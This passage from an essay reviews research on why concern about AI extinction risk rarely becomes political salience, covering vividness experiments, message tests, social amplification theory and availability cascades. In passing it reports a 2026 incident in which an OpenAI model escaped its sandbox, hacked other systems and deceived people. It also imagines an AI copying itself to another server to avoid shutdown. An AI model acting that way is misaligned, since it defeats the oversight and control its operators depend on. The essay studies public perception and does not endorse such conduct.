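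Donations are a closer measure of salience than ratings, because donors have to give up something else they want. But later research suggests that the effect is much smaller than these figures imply. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. The effect was clearest for a photograph of a single poor child. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

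A campaign about losing control of AI has no identified victim like Rokia, because the catastrophe has not happened. If identified victims make so little difference on average, their absence can't explain much of the gap between people's concern about AI and its effect on their votes. Single cases may still matter more in politics than in experiments, since a grieving parent can give interviews and testify to legislators for years.

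### Judging human extinction

People also judge extinction itself in a way that imagery may distort. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It has three outcomes:

- there is no catastrophe
- a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity
- a catastrophe kills everyone

Most people agree that no catastrophe is the best outcome and that everyone dying is the worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people thought it was worse to go from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or from 80 percent dead to everyone dead.

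In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction causes another 1.6 billion. Counting only those deaths, the first step is four times as bad as the second. But survivors of the 80 percent catastrophe could rebuild, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Parfit, who used 99 percent instead of 80, thought the step to extinction was much worse.

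The survey covered 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. They wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad. In one sample, only about a quarter thought the step from a catastrophe with survivors to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to one with survivors. That share rose to about half when the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, including the future that survivors could still have, and to roughly three quarters when they told people that humanity would have an extremely good future if it avoided extinction.

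More people also thought the second step was worse when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, or when it made people sterile instead of killing them. Both versions remove the scenes of mass human death. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the immediate death and suffering distract people from the lost future.

A vivid picture of a catastrophe can hide what makes extinction different, because ruined cities look much the same whether a fifth of humanity survives or nobody does. A few sentences of abstract explanation changed people's answers.

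People made these judgements about how bad an outcome would be while the question was in front of them, so the results don't show that anyone would give extinction more weight later. In the study by Earle and Lindell described above, nobody raised future generations unprompted, so the effect of a reminder may fade once the survey ends.

### Whether vivid messages persuade

In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments and found little support for what many psychologists then assumed, that vivid information persuades people better than dull information. Concrete language was usually no more persuasive than abstract language, and adding pictures or switching from print to video made no consistent difference.

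Case histories were the main exception, since a story about one person often influenced people more than statistics did. But Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason. People make poor use of statistics even when they have no vivid information alongside them, so the stories may have had more influence because the statistics had so little.

They also pointed out that in a typical laboratory experiment, each person receives one message and has little to do except pay attention to it. Outside the laboratory, a warning competes with everything else in the news, and a vivid one might have more effect simply because people notice it. The experiments could therefore have missed the situation in which vividness matters most, which is also the one relevant to public salience.

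The evidence on inattentive audiences does not clearly support that suggestion. In *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) had some people concentrate on a message and others come across it incidentally. Vividness made no difference to those who concentrated. The others remembered less of a vivid message than a plain one and found it less persuasive, apparently because the colourful details distracted them from the argument.

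Later work helps explain when vividness is effective. Smith and Shaffer (2000) found that vivid details help people follow a message if they fit its point, but get in the way otherwise. Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin (2011) found that vividness helped when it was confined to the central point and the arguments were strong, but not when it was applied to background details. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness*, pooled the experiments and found that vivid messages were on average somewhat more persuasive. The effect is probably real but modest, and poorly placed details can easily undo it.

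A robot with glowing red eyes is a memorable image for warning about loss of control of AI, but it misleads by suggesting malice, which the argument for that risk does not assume. A system that quietly copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off would be a vivid example of the risk itself. Wording could matter in the same way, which is why researchers have tested alternative names for antibiotic resistance.

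### Headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest of these experiments on AI warnings. They wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis", a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They carried out three preregistered studies in 2024, which means they published their predictions and methods before collecting the data:

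- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risk, one on immediate harms and one on benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups.

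Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The next table shows how reading about existential risk changed the answers. The last column gives the *p*-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and if none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by luck.

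| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
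| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3 percent of the range and was not significant after the adjustment.

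The results gave little support to the distraction hypothesis. Only one of the seven results for immediate risks was a fall, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, cites the study as evidence that one worry about AI does not generally displace another. That is plausible, but it is safer to conclude only that there was no consistent displacement in the minutes after people read the headlines.

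In Study 3, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two similarly. This suggests that people discount extinction because they doubt it will happen, not because they think it would matter less. Availability should affect such judgments of likelihood. But people could also have good reasons for the doubt, since AI has already produced biased decisions and has not caused an extinction.

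Hoes and Gilardi's study does not isolate the effect of imagery, because headlines about extinction and bias differ not only in vividness but also in severity, familiarity and how far off the danger seems. To test imagery, they would have needed two versions of the same extinction warning, one with a concrete scene and one without.

### A lecture at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer and more forceful warning. Nate Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. The audience answered the same survey before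 and after the event.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 percent to 70 percent.

Much of the 20-point rise in the median comes from the answer format. People chose between seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. The median moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the next one up, so 20 points was the smallest possible rise. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer.

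The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the change the arguments caused. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys in a way the researchers could match, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

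Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that people learn less from an argument they already know.

If so, a plain extinction warning might have more effect on the general public than on this audience. Most people would not sit through an hour of it, but an hour may not be necessary. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a smaller pilot study in which short explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants.

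### Concrete harms or extinction

These results bear on a dispute among people who want stronger AI regulation. Some think campaigners should talk about harms people can connect with their own lives, while others think campaigners should state the risk of extinction plainly.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the case for concrete harms. They offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail:

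- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The first reason fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, in which extinction headlines made people more worried on average. The third is stronger and is close to the imagery explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They reply that viewers already knew images of Hiroshima, and that many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, a threat to humanity can move people when they can picture it from real events, and there are not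 yet such events for AI.

They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Vividness alone did not make a message effective. One in which someone described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health messages. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that theme mattered more than style, and that tangible consequences worked better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". People seem to have responded more to what was at stake for them or their families than to imagery.

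This kind of test can only rank messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to act. The ranking also depends on which messages the researchers include. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The American test had no environmental messages, so its winning theme might have lost to one.

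Warnings about environmental harm came first in the trial reported in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Social Change Lab, which preregistered the trial, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, a possible source of bias in that result. Extinction came last in both countries, and that agreement is the best evidence for the concrete approach.

The reason extinction came last is less clear. The essay suggests that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and "fightable". A planned data centre is all four, because residents can see the site and stop the project at a council meeting. An extinction warning gives people no obvious place to act. Imagery would be only part of that explanation.

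The first argument for stating extinction risk plainly is that doing so is honest. In *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), Soares argued that people who fear a catastrophe should say so directly and often, and that listeners take the danger more seriously when speakers don't seem embarrassed by it. A campaigner who talks about electricity bills while privately worrying about human survival also risks losing trust if people find out.

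Campaigns about concrete harms can also succeed without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. People who organise against a data centre want it moved or cancelled, and developers can often satisfy them by building somewhere else. Supporters of the concrete approach answer that narrow laws can grow. The essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a girl who died after seeing harmful content on Instagram. The act now covers far more than that kind of content, but it grew to cover other online harms to users. It is a larger step from protecting children who use chatbots to limiting how powerful an AI system a company may train.

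An older experiment gives this side some support. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery, and asked what share of failures each reason caused. Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have increased sixfold, from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did nearly as badly. People largely left the missing causes out of their estimates. A public that hears about AI only in connection with jobs and children may likewise leave out loss of control when it judges the danger. This would be even more likely for accumulative risk, which has no short name that most people would recognise.

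Plain warnings may also suit some audiences better than others. The essay that argues against extinction as a public message also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using that message to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Legislators have time for a briefing and the power to act on it. It could therefore make sense for campaigners to use one message for Parliament and another for voters, and political salience could rise without public salience.

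Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between warning about current problems and warning about future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the firm played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment. The account that worked with all the groups began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children. It then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception, before moving on to future catastrophe. The incident gives speakers a real example of loss of control, which they used to lack. Focus groups are too small to show how the country would react, but the order makes sense because each step makes the next easier to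 believe.

The experiments settle some of this dispute. Extinction warnings raise concern, and they don't seem to displace worry about immediate harms. When people compare messages side by side, they find other themes more compelling than extinction. But the experiments measure reactions within minutes or hours, and both sides mainly want AI to still matter to people months later, when something else is in the news.

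None of the ratings in these experiments measures the weight a person gives an issue. For Ruth, the bus driver from Ohio, AI had a weight of 0.02 and a gap of 9 out of 10. If a headline raised the gap to 10, the product of weight and gap would rise from 0.18 to 0.20, still far below immigration at 0.39. For AI to overtake immigration with the gap unchanged, its weight would have to rise to a little over 0.04. A message could double AI's weight without changing how worried Ruth says she is, or make her more worried without changing her vote.

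Some researchers have started to record what people do. More than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also recorded signatures on Change.org in a preregistered experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, although AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in any of the three countries. A signature is better evidence than a rating, but signing takes seconds and participants do it just after the researcher has raised the subject.

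A better test would give some people a warning with a concrete scene and others the same warning without it, and would include a control group. A month later, it would ask everyone an open question about the country's most important problem, without mentioning AI. Until someone runs this test, the nearest substitute is to observe what happens when real warnings reach the public, as they did in September 2026.

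## Social amplification theory and the studies that test it

Outside experiments, most people hear about a scientist's warning from a newspaper, a politician or a neighbour, who has left out some of it and perhaps added something. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for what happens to a warning as it is passed on. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and enormous costs, while some hazards that kill many more people attract little interest.

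### How the framework works

The central idea comes from communications theory, in which a signal passes from a source through transmitters to a receiver, and each transmitter can strengthen or weaken it. Applied to risk, the process has four steps:

1. An event or report, such as a leak or a scientific paper, sends out signals.
2. "Amplification stations" pick up the signals and pass on a selection. They include scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others and may add its own.
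3. People interpret what reaches them. They use mental shortcuts such as availability, compare views with those around them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
4. Their responses have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, stricter regulation or a lasting stigma on a place. Other people react to those effects, so the consequences spread like ripples in a pond.

Scientists can be the first to select which risks get attention. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when Americans were anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that people also breathed in the chemical from leaded petrol. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air.

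Ripple effects can reach people unconnected to the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. Ripple effects can also add to the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

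Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can amplify a risk: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and symbols call to mind. Vivid imagery falls under the last two. A long run of dull reports or a public dispute between experts could therefore raise alarm without vivid imagery.

### Goiânia and household radon

In September 1987, two men took the radioactive source from a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, and sold it for scrap. The scrap dealer saw the caesium powder inside glowing blue and shared it with family and friends. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the authorities checked about 112,000 people and found that 249 were contaminated.

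Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. It has no colour or smell, and it causes lung cancer after years of exposure. The EPA attributes about 21,000 US deaths a year to it. Kasperson and colleagues named it as an example of attenuation, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt.

| Step | Goiânia | Radon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A glowing powder, and people falling ill within days | In 1984, an engineer named Stanley Watras set off radiation alarms on arriving at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, because of radon in his house |
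| Stations | National television, and crowds queuing at Geiger counters | Health officials who urged people to test their homes, and house sellers with a reason to keep quiet |
| Response | Brazilians shunned the city's people and products | Most homeowners did not test |
| Further effects | Lost sales, stigma and opposition to nuclear power | A 1988 law that set a goal for cleaner indoor air, but little public pressure |

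John Petterson, who studied the aftermath in Goiânia, reported that the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half within two weeks, although nobody found contamination in it. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away Goiânia residents, some pilots refused to fly them, and people threw stones at cars with the state's number plates.

The Goiânia accident fits the imagery explanation well, since it had a blue glow, a named child and a specific place. But people could also blame those who had left the machine behind and the officials who should have known about it. Radon comes from rock, so there is nobody to blame, and its victims die one at a time of a disease that most people associate with smoking.

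An episode in New Jersey comes closer to separating blame from imagery. The risk communication specialist Peter Sandman describes how, in 1986, the state planned to move soil contaminated with radium, which gives off radon, to a quarry in Vernon. Thousands of residents protested, although the area had high natural levels of radon and few of them had tested their homes for it. The gas was invisible in both cases, but residents could blame officials for the soil. The comparison isn't perfect, because lorries full of contaminated soil are easy to picture. The episode also fits Kasperson's later view, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012), that distrust of institutions plays an important part in amplification.

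### Hidden hazards

Kasperson and Kasperson (1996), in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, argued that the way institutions handle a risk greatly shapes its effects on society. In an earlier essay, *Hidden Hazards* (1991), the same two researchers had asked why societies overlook some serious dangers until the damage is large. They described five kinds:

- Global elusive hazards build up slowly, cross borders and do diffuse harm after long delays, so people struggle to trace the harm to a cause or hold any one government responsible.
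- Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values lead people to play down the harms and play up the benefits.
- Marginal hazards fall on poor or remote people whom those at the centre rarely see.
- Amplifying hazards do much of their damage through knock-on effects that ordinary risk assessments leave out.
- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

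Accumulative AI risk has most of these features. It is global and slow, and so many systems contribute to it that nobody could say which company caused a collapse. A safety test of a single model would not detect it. Many people see automation as progress, which makes its harms easier to excuse. The risk is less clearly marginal, because a collapse would hurt everyone, though some early harms might fall on people with little influence.

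Kasirzadeh's scenario differs in two ways. It reaches its crisis by 2040, which is fast for a hazard of this type, and its parts are not hidden, since newspapers already report on deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs.

A hazard that is global, slow and hard to attribute can still gain public attention. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of events with high signal value include the report that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. People learned from one scientific finding that a new and possibly catastrophic risk had appeared. For a comparable finding about accumulative AI risk, researchers would have to show that separate harms were adding up, which is harder than demonstrating a chemical reaction.

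### The study of 128 hazard events

The largest early test was Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), *The Social Amplification of Risk: Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Applications*. They compared 128 hazard events, ranging from natural disasters to slow, diffuse pollution, on five measures:

- physical consequences, including casualties and the number of people exposed
- the volume of press coverage, from a news database
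- how laypeople perceived the risk, from panels made up largely of students
- how the public would probably respond, also from panels
- the overall social, economic and political impact, as judged by experts

Coverage was roughly proportional to the physical damage, which suggests the press was less erratic than its critics often assume. Perceived risk and the likelihood of protest were more closely related to the number of people exposed than to the number killed or injured. After the researchers controlled for damage, dread was the only perceived trait that still correlated with coverage. Signs of incompetent management also mattered, especially when people could blame a company or a government agency.

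The result on exposure may be relevant to AI, because hundreds of millions of people already use it and far fewer have suffered serious harm from it. But using a chatbot is different from being exposed to a loss of control over AI, and people may not connect the two.

The study is weaker evidence about behaviour than its size suggests, because panels estimated how the public would respond and experts estimated the impact. If the judges shared a theory about what alarms people, their estimates would agree whether or not the theory was right. A sample of events also leaves out dangers that have not yet produced one, which in 1992 included loss of control and accumulative risk.

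### Passing a warning from person to person

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested what individual stations do by having people play something like the children's game of telephone. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second discussed it with the third, and so on.

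Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next stage and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also diverged in topic, until one was mainly about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding. On average, 87 percent of what was in one chain's final message was missing from another's, compared with 53 percent at the start.

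Negative statements about triclosan declined more slowly than positive ones. The researchers fitted curves in which the number of statements at position *p* is proportional to *p*^−0.62 for negative statements and *p*^−0.96 for positive ones. On these curves, a message that began with 100 statements of each kind would have about 24 negative and 11 positive statements left at the tenth position, and the negative share would have risen from 50 to 69 percent. The number of negative statements would still have fallen by about three quarters, so amplification in this experiment mostly meant that positive statements disappeared faster.

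The chains also changed people's minds. The researchers described a listener's new view of the risk with this equation, in which 0 means not dangerous at all and 1 means extremely dangerous:

new view = old view + *s* × (negative share of the message − old view)

They estimated *s* at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative would move to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58. That person then passes on a message slanted towards the new view. In computer simulations of this process, groups of like-minded people soon bent any message to fit what they already believed, even one that started on the opposite side. A neutral message in a neutral group could drift to either extreme by chance.

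The evidence is weak for one part of the loop, in which people's opinions of a risk shape how they pass on information about it. The correlation between how dangerous people thought triclosan was and how they slanted the message was only 0.25. The researchers also measured those opinions after the conversations, so the conversations may have shaped the opinions too.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread affects how people pass on information about a risk. They had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. On average, 74 percent of the statements people then wrote about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives.

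In Jagiello and Hills's study, the nuclear messages were more negative overall than the food messages. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the chains about food, and Jagiello and Hills concluded that it grew faster for the dreaded topic. However, when they compared the two trends directly, they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.622), so the overall difference is the safer conclusion. People's own sense of risk rose by similar amounts in both groups.

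They also tried to correct the drift. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. The sixth person on one branch saw only the previous message, while the sixth person on the other also read the original articles. Reading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61 to 20 percent, but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. With only seven chains per topic, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. People who already knew more about a topic changed their minds less and passed on messages that were less negative.

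These experiments weaken the case that amplification depends on pictures. Jagiello and Hills removed the pictures from their articles, and negativity still grew. The text did contain some vivid imagery, since one article described a pine forest near Chernobyl turning red and dying. If warnings about AI spread in the same way, most of the argument that people could lose control of it would drop out, and many people would end up worried but unable to say how the catastrophe would happen.

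The chains can help explain high concern about AI but not its low salience, because participants had only one topic to discuss.

### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives a rival account of how alarm spreads. In an availability cascade, people adopt a belief because they hear others express it, and as more people express it, the belief comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible. Alarm can spread this way even if the message stays the same.

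People join a cascade for two reasons. Some know little about the subject and assume that others know more, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others want approval or fear criticism, so they repeat what seems to be the accepted view whatever they privately think, which is a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call those who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whether campaigners, companies or officials.

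Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978, a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming reports in the local newspaper and began going door to door. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. People who questioned the evidence risked being called accomplices in a cover-up. In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein write that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

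The campaigners made a vivid danger out of underground chemicals, which are hard to picture. Gibbs described taking a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Imagery can therefore come from a campaign as well as from the hazard itself, and a risk might lack pictures partly because nobody has organised to supply them.

Cascades can also explain why people respond very differently to similar risks. Suppose ten neighbours live near a factory. The first will complain regardless of what others do, the second will complain once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up complaining. If the second neighbour were slightly more cautious and waited for two complaints, only the first would complain, though the factory would be just as dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that this is why one risk can attract tight regulation while another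 that experts consider equivalent counts as "part of normal life". They also point out that nuclear power was widely accepted in France but widely feared in the United States.

The theory suggests one reason why private concern about AI might not give it public salience. People may worry but say nothing, because they never hear anyone else mention it or because they fear sounding foolish. Soares's advice to talk about extinction without embarrassment makes sense as an attempt to remove these barriers. If this explanation is right, AI could suddenly become a major public issue without any new evidence about the danger.

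Cascades are hard to identify beforehand, though easy to see in hindsight. Nobody had measured how ready the residents of Love Canal were to speak up, so the theory would have fitted equally well if Gibbs had been ignored. An informational cascade can also be hard to distinguish from people responding sensibly to the same bad news.

### Criticisms of the amplification framework

The framework of Kasperson and colleagues also has a hindsight problem. Its four steps describe both Goiânia and radon, but they can't be used to predict which one will cause an uproar. Kasperson and colleagues accepted this in 1988, when they called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory could ever predict public reactions. The framework did lead to testable questions, including those in the chain experiments, but those experiments tested how people pass on messages, and the framework also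 covers regulators, markets and lawsuits.

The social amplification framework has also been criticised for its treatment of the media. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a large study funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and other public bodies, examined British newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 and how people made sense of it. The study found that people combined news reports with personal experience and other knowledge, while the media tried to reflect their audiences' concerns. It concluded that the framework had raised useful questions but could not fully explain such varied media or their relationship with audiences.

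Kasperson and colleagues had allowed for some of this by treating every recipient as a station and noting that transmitters tailor messages to what they expect receivers to want. But in their basic model, messages still pass from a source to a receiver, which fits television news better than a public that chooses its own news and publishes its own comments.

The hardest problem is the word "amplified", because it suggests that there is a correct level to compare against. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, since the public's response is part of what a risk does to society. Yet they chose their examples by comparing public concern with expert assessments. They also warned that attenuation can lead to "underestimation and underresponse", though it is hard to see how people could underestimate a risk that had no correct level.

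The chain experiments compare a message with an earlier version of itself, so Moussaïd and colleagues could tell that a message had become more negative by the tenth person without knowing how dangerous triclosan is. The same method could show whether newspapers make a research paper on AI sound more frightening than the original, but not whether people worry too much, which depends on the actual danger. Scientists can estimate radon's danger from cancer rates among miners who breathed the gas, but there are no such data for loss of control of AI.

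### Whether people exaggerate or neglect AI risk

Without an agreed level of risk, some researchers think society exaggerates the danger of an AI catastrophe, and others think it neglects it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that existential risk from AI is exaggerated. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers treated machine consciousness as likely or only a matter of time. Others estimated the probability of catastrophe, which Bareis and colleagues think makes speculation look precise. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues also argue that words like "rogue" and "apocalyptic" attract attention that politicians could otherwise give to present harms.

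This is a fair criticism of the papers reviewed, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because people can argue badly for a true conclusion. The review also covers only articles that two academic databases listed by September 2024, while much of the debate has taken place in books and blogs. The standard argument that humans could lose control of AI does not require the AI to be conscious.

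Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers including a vice president at Google, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to a 2023 statement in which prominent experts called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They accept that extinction is possible but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. To do without us, it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to step in while that was being built. They also argue that governments can pass only so many laws, and that time spent on extinction leaves less for surveillance, cybersecurity and jobs.

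*Big bang, low bar*, an article in *Royal Society Open Science*, defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. It presents recent debates about AI as stark examples of well-qualified commentators overlooking this principle.

The principle is demanding. Suppose a government decides it can ignore a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. A catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people would have the same expected loss only if its chance were 1 in 800 million. Someone who calls extinction "very unlikely" might mean 1 in 1,000, which is 800,000 times too high.

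Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They object that an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. But the calculation above doesn't involve an infinite loss. A better objection is that the threshold is so low that many far-fetched disasters would pass it, and governments can't give priority to all of them. The principle gives us reason to look into a danger before dismissing it, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it.

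Richards and colleagues also point out that the world spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, although one could wipe us out. That example partly supports the other side, because governments have taken this very unlikely catastrophe seriously, even though they haven't made it a top priority. Astronomers track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's course.

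Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice the danger in time. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are reassuring only if someone is watching for them and can act. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 might count as a warning sign, but people who think the risk is exaggerated and those who think it is neglected never agreed beforehand on what would count as one.

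The claim that talk of extinction crowds out other problems is also hard to settle. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it among people reading headlines, but nobody has shown the same for legislatures, which have a fixed number of sitting days.

Those who think a risk is exaggerated mostly cite speeches, headlines and academic papers, while those who think it is neglected can cite votes, budgets and laws. Society could amplify a risk in what people say about it and attenuate it in what they do, as Americans may be doing with AI.

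## Media studies of AI risk, and the warnings of September 2026

Researchers have applied the amplification framework to AI by counting what people write about it. One study concludes that experts made AI frightening before it had caused any disaster. Another finds that newspapers had limited influence over which AI risks their readers discussed. In September 2026, an insider's warning drew far more views than earlier ones, although it contained almost nothing readers could picture.

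### Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a study by Neri and Cozman, who used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. The association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. People mostly associated AI with existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, and much less with ordinary harms.

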